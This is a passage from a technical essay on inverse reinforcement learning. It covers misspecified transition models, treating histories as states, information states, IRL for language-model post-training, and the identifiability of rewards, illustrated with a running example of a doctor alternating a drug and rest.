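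The proof has two cases, because the observer's transition probabilities differ from the true ones and the environment where the reward will be used cannot match both. In the first case, that environment differs from the expert's world. Two rewards can have the same averages in the expert's world, and so produce identical behavior there, but make different actions optimal in the new environment. The observer cannot tell which of the two produced the record. In the second case, the reward will be used in the expert's own world, which differs from the observer's model. Some rewards that have the same averages in the model make different actions optimal in that world, and the observer cannot choose between them.

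The error in the transition probabilities can be tiny. Suppose the drug works in 80% of months and the observer believes the figure is 80.1%. If −199 is added to the reward for a normal month on the drug and 801 to the reward for a high one, the additions average exactly 0 by the observer's figure, so the observer cannot rule them out. Their true average is 1, which is enough to change which drug is best. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5.

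Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails in the worst case when rewards are unrestricted, but they don't show that typical inferences are this bad. The smaller the error, the larger the additions have to be, and few people would believe that a doctor's reward contains −199 and 801. An observer who limits the size of the rewards, or lets them depend only on the state, rules out many of these examples.

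Skalse and Abate have a similar result for small errors in the expert's policy, which an observer must expect because a finite record never gives the policy exactly. A behavioural model is robust to these errors only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. They prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, including the maximum causal entropy model. Under that model, a doctor who very slightly prefers the drug and a doctor who very slightly prefers rest both choose almost at random, though their aims are opposite. Their proof shows this failure only for rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice.

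But ignoring memory can make a strongly motivated expert look nearly indifferent. The alternating doctor cares a good deal about relief, but in the one-state model appears not to care whether the patient gets the drug. Suppose the record has 21 visits. If it starts with a dose, it contains 11 doses and 10 rests, and the maximum causal entropy estimate of the value of relief is 0.2 + log(11/10), or about 0.30. If it starts with a rest, the estimate is about 0.10, which is less than the 0.2 cost of a dose, so whether the observer thinks the treatment is worthwhile depends on which visit came first.

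These theorems are about a wrong Markov model of a Markov world, and Skalse and Abate leave worlds with memory to future work. To apply the theorems to a world with memory, we first have to put the relevant part of its history into the state. For the drug, three states are enough: the last visit was a rest, a dose that worked or a dose that failed. The world is then an MDP in which a dose works only after a rest. The observer's model can use the same three states, but in it a dose works after any of them. The two sets of transition probabilities differ, so the theorem applies. Skalse and Abate assume a finite number of states, so the same step works for any world whose relevant history fits into a finite number of them.

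Strictly, this covers only an observer who tracks the three states but has the wrong probabilities. The observer in the drug example also merges the three states into one, so never considers alternation as a possible policy.

### Why performance is safer than the objective

Small errors in the dynamics do not have to be expensive. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a maximum causal entropy learner whose environment differs from the expert's. They compared two policies: π₁, which the learner gets from an expert in the learner's own environment, and π₂, which it gets from an expert in the other one. With a reward that depends only on the state,

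| V(π₁) − V(π₂) | ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The gap d is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any one state and action, and it lies between 0 and 2. In one of their examples the loss is directly proportional to d.

The bound is useful only when d is small. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the multiplier is 90. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, on totals that can reach 10, d has to be below about 0.011, so the model can misplace only about half a percentage point of probability in any state. In the drug example, the model assigns probability 1 to a second dose in a row working, but in the world it never works, so d is 2 and the bound is useless.

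Viano and colleagues also designed a more cautious learner. During training, an imaginary opponent takes control with some fixed probability and makes the worst available move. In four grid worlds and a related task with a more complicated reward, the standard learner did worse as the expert's environment became more different from its own, while the cautious one stayed closer to the best achievable performance. The cautious learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise. They recommend giving the opponent control with probability about d/2, which makes sense if memory has only a weak effect on the world, but in the drug example the opponent would be in control all the time.

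*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) later proved a more useful bound. The difference between a policy's value in a fitted model and in the world is at most a constant times the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the world. The drug model has no error on the alternating doctor's visits. But a policy that doses by coin flip gives a dose straight after another dose at a quarter of all visits, and the model is wrong at every one of those. Testing the model on more of the doctor's records would therefore not reveal the error, but a short trial of the learned policy would.

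All of these bounds are about performance, and a learner can perform well with a badly wrong reward. An example is the observer who thinks that the mild drug works in 80.1% of months. If the true reward is 1 for a normal month and 0 for a high one, the observer's reward, with the additions, is −198 for a normal month on the drug and 801 for a high one. In the observer's model, this reward leads to the same prescriptions as the true reward, so the observer imitates the doctor well. But if the manufacturer then improves the drug until it works in 90% of months, the true reward gives the drug an average of 0.9, while the observer's reward gives it about −98. The observer therefore predicts that the doctor will stop prescribing the improved drug.

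How much these bounds help depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2023) separate two uses of IRL. Whether the reward captures the expert's real intentions is all that matters when the aim is to find out what someone wants, but it matters little for imitation, as long as the reward helps the learner behave well. Viano and colleagues consider an observer who picks a training environment, infers a reward there and then uses it in the learner's own environment. They object that this can recover the expert's true intention only if the training environment happens to be close to the expert's, which the observer cannot check because the expert's environment is unknown. Their cautious learner aims instead for a policy that performs reasonably well across a range of environments.

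*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on the reward itself, for problems with several decision-makers. For every reward that explains the behaviour in the true problem, there is a similar reward that explains it in the estimated problem. The difference between the two is bounded by an amount that depends on the errors in the transition probabilities and in the estimated policy. But this only shows that the candidates include a good answer. They may also include the reward with −198 and 801, and the observer still has to choose among them.

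Watching the expert in more than one environment narrows the set of rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. Two environments can suffice if their dynamics differ enough, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method chooses which environment to show the expert next, and it learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. If the expert does not quite fit the behavioural model, the method's guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The guarantees assume that every environment is an MDP.

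In the drug example, a second environment could not correct the observer's estimate, but it could reveal a problem. Suppose that in another clinic the drug works for only 60% of rested patients, and the doctor there has the same reward and still alternates. The observer again sees an even split, solves 0.6v = 0.2 and concludes that relief is worth about 0.33, compared with 0.2 in the first clinic. Neither estimate is close to the true value of 1, and averaging over more clinics would not fix that. But two doctors who supposedly share one objective now seem to have different ones, which suggests that something is wrong with the model.

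### Good predictions from the wrong objective

Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, raise a similar worry about proposals to use IRL to teach AI systems human values. They note that an observer can be wrong about which actions are available to a person, what information the person has, and what the person's long-term plans are. An observer who thinks that someone could have taken an action, when in fact they couldn't, may conclude that the person dislikes it. This happens easily in a world with memory. For example, a doctor will seem to dislike an expensive drug if the observer doesn't know the insurer's rule about trying cheaper ones first.

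In their example about plans, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would bring that below 99%. Choosing the explanation that predicts best would then mean choosing the wrong one. A learner trained on that explanation might do the boring task for 99 days and then skip the step on day 100 that achieves the goal.

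Steinhardt and Evans worry that a model with the right goal may still predict what someone does less well than a model with the wrong one. They take seriously the objection that someone who works towards a goal goes about it differently from someone who enjoys the work, so the right goal should help a model predict the details. But they point out that although linguists' theories describe sentences as trees, models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated language as a simple sequence.

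They also ran a simulation in which the observer mistakes a pattern over time for randomness, much as in the drug example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The observer assumes that she is rational apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, the observer is very confident that Alice doesn't think the task is worth the effort. When she does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to chance. A second observer, who allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task. The first observer's error comes from its model of Alice's behaviour, not from memory in the world.

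The length of each person's record also matters. Steinhardt and Evans expect most data on human behaviour to be short snapshots of many people, with few long records of individuals. In a snapshot, people who act differently may have different plans or may be at different stages of the same plan. Suppose an observer sees one visit from each of a million of the alternating doctor's patients. Half are getting the drug and half are resting. Without the previous visit, even an observer who suspects that treatment depends on past visits could not distinguish this doctor from one who tosses a coin.

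They suggest, as one remedy, finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. In the drug example, the important prediction is what the doctor does at the visit after a dose. The one-state model gives a 50% chance of another dose, but in the full record the doctor never gives one at that visit.

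## Can the whole history be treated as the state?

Yes, every process is Markov if the state is everything that has happened so far. The next state is the history h with the latest action a and the new observation o appended, and its probability is P(o | h, a). Earlier states cannot improve that forecast, because h already contains them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, call the Markov property trivial in this setting. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses the same construction, under the name "complete information state", to turn any POMDP into an MDP.

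Any theorem that allows an unlimited number of states therefore also covers worlds with memory. But Cohen and colleagues add that the point of an MDP is that a finite set of states makes inference more tractable, and the number of histories is unlimited.

### What it costs

Suppose there are two drugs, and each reading is either normal or high. From a given first reading, each visit multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so there are 4ᵗ after t visits, or about a million after ten visits and 1.1 trillion after twenty. A policy based on the whole history has to specify what to do after each one. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes such policies as hard to optimise, implement or even represent.

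Averaging also stops working, because no patient has the same history twice. Other patients' records help for only the first few visits. If drugs and readings vary freely, a million patients provide only about one example of each history by the tenth visit.

A planner has a similar problem because it cannot reuse the values it has calculated. An exact planner therefore has to search a tree that branches at every drug and every reading. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 44 visits away make up less than 1% of the possible total, so the planner could stop after 44 visits. The tree would still have about 3 × 10²⁶ endpoints, and an IRL algorithm would have to search it again for every trial reward.

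### Compressing a history without loss

Most of a history is usually irrelevant to what happens next. Suppose that a decision-maker keeps a summary z and updates it at each step from the old summary, the action and the new observation. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call z an information state if it meets two conditions for every history h and action a:

E[ reward | h, a ] = r(z, a)

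P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

The first condition is that z gives the expected reward as accurately as the full history, h, does. The second is that z predicts its own next value, z′, as well as h does. The second condition holds if z predicts the next observation as well as h does, because z′ is calculated from z, the action and that observation.

Planning with an information state is as good as planning on full histories. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward, which depends only on z. One step earlier, the value is the expected reward plus the expected value of z′, and both depend only on z. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) also notes that the usual proof for MDPs applies word for word with the information state in place of the state. The proof also works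 for the maximum causal entropy recursion, so an observer who knows the right summary of the history can run standard IRL on it.

In the drug example, the last action is enough. A dose works if the last visit was a rest and fails if it was a dose. With v again standing for the unknown value of relief, the rewards are:

| Last visit | Today | Reward today |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Dose | v − 0.2 |
| Rest | Rest | 0 |
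| Dose | Dose | −0.2 |
| Dose | Rest | 0 |

The doctor gives the drug after every rest and never after a dose. Ng and Russell's inequalities now require only that v is at least 0.2, which allows the true value of 1. The model without memory allowed only 0.2. For any v above 0.2, the best policy in the repaired model is to alternate, which earns 0.4 per visit, the same as the doctor. So the observer can perform as well as the doctor, although the value of relief could still be anything above 0.2.

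A less consistent doctor would reveal more about v. Under the maximum causal entropy model, with one visit left, a doctor with v = 1 gives the drug after a rest 69% of the time. An observer who knows that frequency can calculate v = 0.2 + log(0.69/0.31) = 1.

### Windows, automata and predictions

The last action is a window of one step. More generally, *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) points out that if the next state depends only on the last few states and the action, a window containing those states is an information state. A short window takes little computation, but with two drugs and two readings, a window of k visits has 4ᵏ possible values, so a long window has the same problem as the whole history.

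Some facts also stay relevant forever. For example, the insurer pays for an expensive drug only after two cheaper ones, A and B, have failed. If A failed three years ago, a one-year window no longer includes that failure. A finite automaton has a fixed set of nodes and a rule for moving between them after each action and observation. It can track the failures with four nodes: neither drug has failed, only A has, only B has, or both have.

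A regular decision process is a history-dependent environment in which some finite automaton tracks everything that matters for the next observation and reward. Reward machines apply the same idea to the goal. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) consider automata most natural when someone can specify the relevant pattern or infer it from data. The insurer's rule is easy to specify, but a drug's gradual loss of effect is harder to represent with a few nodes.

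A predictive state representation uses forecasts as the state. Take the patients who may or may not respond to a drug, where responders have normal readings in 90% of months on it and the others in 10%. Let p be the probability that the next reading on the drug is normal. For a new patient, p is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the new value of p after each month on the drug:

after a normal reading, p′ = 1 − 0.09/p

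after a high reading, p′ = 0.09/(1 − p)

A normal reading followed by a high one takes p from 0.5 to 0.82 and back to 0.5. Two high readings take it from 0.5 to 0.18 and then to 0.11. These are the same forecasts as before, but the calculation doesn't involve responders. A belief state would track the odds of being a responder, while p is a forecast of something the doctor can observe.

One forecast is enough here because there are only two kinds of patient. In general, the state is a list of forecasts, each giving the probability of a series of observations if the decision-maker takes a given series of actions. The list may be short, but its entries can take infinitely many values, so a planner still cannot use a table with one row per state. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) estimates the value of a history as a weighted sum of its features, because there are too many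 histories to value one by one.

### When the summary leaves something out

An MDP always has an optimal policy that is fixed over time and gives one action for each state. Sinha and Mahajan show that this can fail when the summary is not an information state. A policy that changes over time may then beat every fixed one, and a fixed policy that acts partly at random may beat every deterministic fixed one.

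Both can happen in the drug example. Suppose the doctor keeps no notes and cannot remember what the patient received last time. Giving the drug at every visit loses 0.2 per visit, and never giving it earns nothing. Giving it with probability p at each visit earns p(1 − p) − 0.2p per visit, which reaches its maximum of 0.16 at p = 0.4. If the doctor also has a calendar, giving the drug at every other scheduled visit earns the full 0.4.

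This matters for IRL because an observer may mistake the forgetful doctor's randomness for a preference. In the record, the doctor gives the drug at 40% of visits, and it works 60% of the time. An observer who ignores the past and uses the maximum causal entropy model solves 0.6v − 0.2 = log(0.4/0.6) and finds that relief is worth −0.34. This would mean that the doctor wanted the patient to be in pain. Adding the last action to the observer's state would not fix the error, because the doctor's choice does not depend on that action. The observer needs to know both how the drug works and what the doctor could remember.

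A summary of the history can omit a little information without much loss. Sinha and Mahajan also describe approximate information states, which satisfy the two conditions up to some error. The loss from planning with these states shrinks as the errors do. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) likewise bounds the loss from using a summary that is easier to compute.

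### Predicting and acting

Often nobody knows in advance what the summary should contain, so a program has to learn it. A common approach is to train the summary to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues object that prediction is only a step towards earning reward and may need a much larger summary than earning reward does. For example, if a patient's record includes the weather on the day of each visit, the summary would have to hold a lot of information for forecasting the weather that doesn't help the doctor choose a drug.

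Kar and colleagues instead train the summary on reward. Their program has a memory with a fixed number of possible states. At each step, one neural network chooses the next memory state, partly at random, from the old memory state, the last action and the new observation. A second network chooses the action from the memory state alone. The program treats both choices as actions, and after each run it adjusts their probabilities according to the rewards that followed. They prove that, on average, these adjustments follow the gradient of expected reward even when the observations and rewards depend on the whole history.

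They tested the program on five simulated tasks: two mazes in which different places look alike, a pole to balance using only velocities, a machine with hidden wear, and a course of treatment in which toxicity and drug resistance build up unseen. They compared it with two versions of a prediction-based method that used summaries of the same size. Over ten runs, the reward-based program had the highest median score on all five tasks, though it improved less steadily on some. It converges to a policy that small changes can't improve, but that policy may not be the best possible.

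A summary can also predict well but omit something that affects the reward. Hung and colleagues give an example from their work on choosing designs to test. With a single aim, a useful summary consists of the current forecasts for each design and the best result so far. With several aims, two situations can have the same forecasts and best result for each aim, yet testing the same design yields much more reward in one than in the other.

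An IRL learner cannot train its summary on reward in this way, because it has no reward data. It could use its current trial reward, but a summary trained on that reward might omit the facts that would show the reward is wrong. If the trial reward doesn't depend on dizziness, for example, the summary may not record which patients have had it. The learner would then have trouble detecting that the doctor avoids the strong drug for those patients.

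Prediction is therefore the safer criterion for an IRL learner. If the reward depends only on the action and the observation that follows it, a summary that gives the right probabilities for the next observation also gives the right expected reward, whatever the reward function is. The learner needs the extra memory because it does not know the reward.

If the reward depends on more of the past than the learner's summary records, the learner has to add to the summary. For example, a doctor may want three normal readings in a row, even though the number of normal readings so far may not help predict the next one. The learner can assume which past events might matter to the doctor and track those, or it can look for clues in the doctor's actions. If the doctor consistently treats two patients with the same summary differently, the summary is probably missing something the doctor uses. Identical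 treatment is weaker evidence that the summary is complete, because a missing fact might matter only when a new drug becomes available.

Without the rewards, the observer may also lack information about the world. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* recommends including past costs in the history if the learner receives them, because they can carry information about the hidden state. If a doctor learns from outcomes that are never recorded, even the observer's complete history contains less information than the doctor's.

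### Language models

Large language models are a practical case in which the state is the whole history. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model writes "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is".

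In text generation, the transition probabilities are known, which removes one of the main difficulties of using histories as states. The learner does not have to estimate these probabilities from repeated cases, and it can generate any number of new texts from any starting point. The number of states is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A neural network compresses the text so far to calculate the probabilities of the next token, but its internal summary is not guaranteed to be an information state.

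The transition is known only while the model is writing. In a conversation, the user's replies come from a history-dependent environment. Kar and colleagues use a chatbot as their example, since a reply such as "yes" makes sense only given what came before. The studies below mostly concern single responses.

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to predict the expert's next token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) formulates the IRL alternative as a contest in which one part of the program adjusts a reward to score expert texts above the model's own, while another adjusts the model to raise its score.

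*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each token of a solution to a maths or coding problem. As in the maximum causal entropy method, the gradient compares the expert's texts with those that the current reward predicts. Computing the gradient exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so *rePIRL* samples texts from the model being trained and weights each one by exp(r)/π, where r is the text's total reward and π is the model's probability of writing it. The weights correct for the difference between the texts that the model writes and those that the reward predicts.

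They took 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems, with four solutions to each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained two small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. For the smaller one, the average scores were:

| Training | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.5% |
| Cloning the solutions | 20.6% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| Correct answers plus the inferred reward | 33.5% | 27.7% |

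The inferred reward added 1.8 points in maths and 3.6 in coding for the smaller model, and 3.2 and 4.3 for the larger one. But the training also used a check on whether each answer was correct, and the inferred reward had only 5 to 10% of that check's weight. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues removed the check from the reward, and the smaller model still improved by 13.6% on a set of 500 maths problems. They take this as evidence that the method recovers a reward consistent with the expert's policy. It is better evidence that the reward is useful for training, since many rewards could raise the score.

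A reward that separates expert texts from the model's texts may measure style instead of quality. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tried to prevent this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their good examples include the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer, and their bad examples include expert solutions to which they added errors. Style alone therefore no longer separates the two groups.

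Fanconi and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad set of science questions. The inferred reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, although this count takes the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which differed in how often they scored the text. A single score at the end worked best in seven combinations, while a score for every token could fail badly. On arithmetic, one model reached 85.8% with a single score and 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. They blame noise, because scoring every token gives the reward many more chances to be wrong.

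The same rewards helped in choosing among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. The rewards could also be used to locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues altered one step of a correct solution, the reward fell most sharply within seven tokens of the change in up to 86.1% of cases, about 30 points above chance.

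Some records contain only the expert's answers, without the reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to recognise the reference answers and uses the judge's score as the only reward, leaving the model to develop its own reasoning.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compresses the text much further. Its reward depends on eight measured features of a complete response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length, and on the squares and products of these features. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature totals, the reward misses anything the expert cares about that the features do not capture, but anyone can inspect how it scores a response.

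The experts were all language models. The main experiment used 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children to train a model with 3 billion parameters. Another language model compared the results with the original model's responses. Excluding ties, the trained model won 79.0% of comparisons after fine-tuning and 85.8% after further training on the inferred reward. For a second model, the corresponding figures were 50.1% and 61.8%, but training it directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%.

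Inspecting the reward also revealed that it favoured length, because the expert responses tended to be longer than the original model's. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the reward fixed during training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the experts, and the win rate was only 58.1%. The reward now tended to score the model's responses above the experts'. When they kept refitting the reward to the model's latest responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

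Refitting solves the training problem, but it makes the reward harder to interpret as the expert's objective. The reward must distinguish the expert's texts from the current model's, so it changes as the model changes. Wiliński and colleagues note that its signal weakens as the two sets of texts become alike. If the reward works only while it is being refitted, it cannot be carried over to a new situation.

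Fanconi and colleagues have the best evidence of something more stable. They used rewards trained on one subject to choose among another model's answers in a different subject, and the choices beat random ones in all 12 such combinations. But all three subjects have questions with definite correct answers, so a general preference for sound reasoning would be enough to pass this test. The result does not show that the method could recover the different aims of two experts who reason equally well.

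## How much can behaviour reveal about the objective when everything depends on history?

Even in a Markov world, unlimited data on an expert's behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. The problem is worse if the reward may depend on the whole history, because for every possible policy there is then some reward that fits it. To infer a reward that does more than restate the behaviour, an observer has to add an assumption or watch the expert in a different environment.

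### What behaviour settles in a Markov world

Identifiability means how far unlimited data on behaviour would fix the reward. Under the maximum causal entropy model, there is an exact answer. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ]

This change is called potential shaping. Each month it adds Φ of the patient's present state to the doctor's reward and subtracts γΦ of the next state. After discounting, next month's addition cancels this month's subtraction, so over time only Φ(s₀) is left, and the doctor cannot influence the patient's first state.

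Suppose drug A gives a normal reading in 80% of months and drug B in 30%, whatever the present reading. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for a normal reading and 0 for a high one. Shaping then subtracts 7.2 from the reward for prescribing A and 2.7 from the reward for prescribing B, so it lowers A's reward by 4.5 more than B's. But A is also more likely to lead to a normal reading, which adds 10 to next month's reward. This advantage is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which cancels the difference, so the doctor prescribes as before.

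Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every reward that fits a given policy has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

where V can be any function of the state. Whichever V the observer picks, it turns out to be the value function for the resulting reward. Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ only by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

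The ambiguity does no harm while the drugs stay the same. But if the manufacturer improves drug B until it also works in 80% of months, and the doctor has no other reason to prefer either drug, the doctor should choose each half the time. An observer who had settled on the shaped reward would still penalise B by 4.5 less than the other drug, with nothing to offset the difference, and would predict B at 99% of visits. Shaping is safer if the shaping term depends on the reading that follows, because its average then adjusts to the new drug. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

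### Counting rewards over histories

The same formula holds with a history h in place of the state s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to very general state spaces, so using histories as states causes no technical difficulty.

Suppose there are two drugs, two possible readings and three visits, starting from a given first reading. The doctor can face 1 history at the first visit, 4 at the second and 16 at the third, or 21 in all. The reward assigns a number to each drug after each history, which makes 42 numbers. Behaviour gives only one number per history, the probability of choosing the first drug. This leaves 21 degrees of freedom in the reward, so the observer can choose V(h) freely for each history.

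Behaviour also leaves half of the reward undetermined in an infinite-horizon MDP with two actions. If the state is one of two readings, that half is only two free numbers, however long treatment lasts, but when the reward depends on the whole history, there are about 350,000 free numbers after ten visits.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in advance. In Rust's bus-engine model, the cost of a new engine is part of the specification. Kang shows that if one action, a₀, has a known reward of zero in every state, then

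V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ·E[ V(s′) | s, a₀ ]

This equation has only one solution, which determines every other reward. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. The assumption still affects predictions about a new drug because it amounts to choosing one shaped reward over the others.

When behaviour depends on history, this method needs data the observer is unlikely to have. Suppose a₀ means giving no drug. Working out V(h) then requires the doctor's choices after one visit without the drug, after two in a row, after three, and so on. A doctor who prescribes the drug 69% of the time after every visit without it will go ten visits in a row without prescribing it only about once in 120,000 tries.

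### An objective that explains anything

If V(h) is zero for every history, the formula gives r(h, a) = log π(a | h). This reward is higher for actions the doctor is more likely to take. A reward of this form fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the doctor always takes the same action after a given history, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other also fits.

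Such a reward doesn't explain why the doctor acts as they do. Since V is zero everywhere, the doctor does not need to consider the future. In a new situation, the observer can use the reward only to recommend what the doctor used to do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting rewards of this form by their version of IRL is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, even with a finite record, so the observer would be doing behavioural cloning.

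A reward that depends only on the present state and action is easier to refute. Suppose the same three visits form an MDP whose reward doesn't change between visits. The doctor's policy has two numbers per visit, one for each reading, so six in all. The reward has four numbers, and behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to all of them. Finding the reward therefore uses at most three of the six observations, which leaves at least three to test it. For example, only immediate rewards matter at the last visit, and the rewards that explain the doctor's choices there must also explain the earlier choices. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which this kind of record determines the reward up to a constant.

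In an MDP with no last visit, these checks are unavailable. Even so, under the maximum causal entropy model, no Markov reward can explain a doctor who consistently treats two patients in the same state differently. A reward over histories can explain even that doctor. There are 42 unknowns and only 21 observations, so no behaviour could count against the claim that the doctor is pursuing an objective.

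### Preferring simple objectives

One natural response is to prefer simple rewards. "Win the game" is a much shorter description than a table of every move a strong player would make. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build this preference into a general theory for judging whether an observed system is better described as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule.

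Their agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, and it acts in an environment whose next observation may depend on the whole past. At each step, it takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. With two actions, one of which is always best, the probability that a goal u gives to a record of T actions is then

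P(actions | u) = 1 / ( (T + 1) · C(T, k) )

where k is the number of actions that were best for u, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. The observer multiplies this likelihood by a prior probability for u.

In the earlier example, a drug works only if the patient did not take it at the previous visit. If the goal is relief with a small penalty per dose, a doctor who alternates between drug and rest over 20 visits makes the best choice every time. This goal has a likelihood of 1/21. The goal of giving as many doses as possible matches only 10 of the 20 actions, so its likelihood is about 185,000 times smaller.

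For the prior, Orseau and colleagues suggest Solomonoff's 2^−ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is the length in bits of a program that computes u. Each extra bit halves the prior probability. With 20 visits, the goal of relief would still be more probable than the other goal even if its program were 17 bits longer. They call this approach "universal IRL" and describe it as inverting AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Universal IRL would infer the reward from the actions.

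AIXI in its original form maximises a reward signal that arrives with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to utility functions over entire histories, which better fits an expert with aims of its own. They had to interpret the fact that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a while. This can be read as meaning either that the agent might die at that point or that it does not know what comes next. An observer inferring such an agent's objective from its behaviour would have to know which interpretation the agent uses.

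Orseau and colleagues tested a much smaller version of their theory. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, following paths that the experimenters chose. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the last move and the square in front. The odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to a balloon. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. But when the triangle abandoned one balloon for another, only a version that allowed goals to change classified it as an agent.

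The test shows that the calculation can distinguish purposeful movement from simple reactions when the observer already has a short list of goals, but not that anyone can find an unknown goal among all computable ones. The planner also used the triangle's position as the state, so it solved an ordinary MDP and never had to handle histories.

Preferring simpler rewards also does little to identify the objective when the behaviour is simple. A reward for alternating between drug and rest predicts the doctor's record as well as the goal of relief does, and its program may be just as short. But if a new version of the drug worked at every visit, a doctor rewarded for alternating would keep alternating, while a doctor seeking relief would give the drug every time.

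### Hiding the policy in the planner or the beliefs

More complicated behaviour does not solve the problem either. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who knows the expert's policy π perfectly but not how rational the expert is. The observer has to find both a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. Any pair with p(R) = π fits. Their setting covers worlds with memory, because the state can contain the whole history.

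For every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

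All three pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation of π can be. A program that contains the true planner and the true reward can compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Turning that shortest program into any of the three pairs takes only a few more lines. A preference for short programs therefore gives the observer no reason to choose the true pair.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true pair causes a similar problem. A doctor who wants her patients to be well and plans competently behaves exactly like a doctor who wants them to be ill and always plans for the opposite of what she wants. The second description is only slightly longer. If the observer cannot rule out any reward, then whatever policy a learner follows, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

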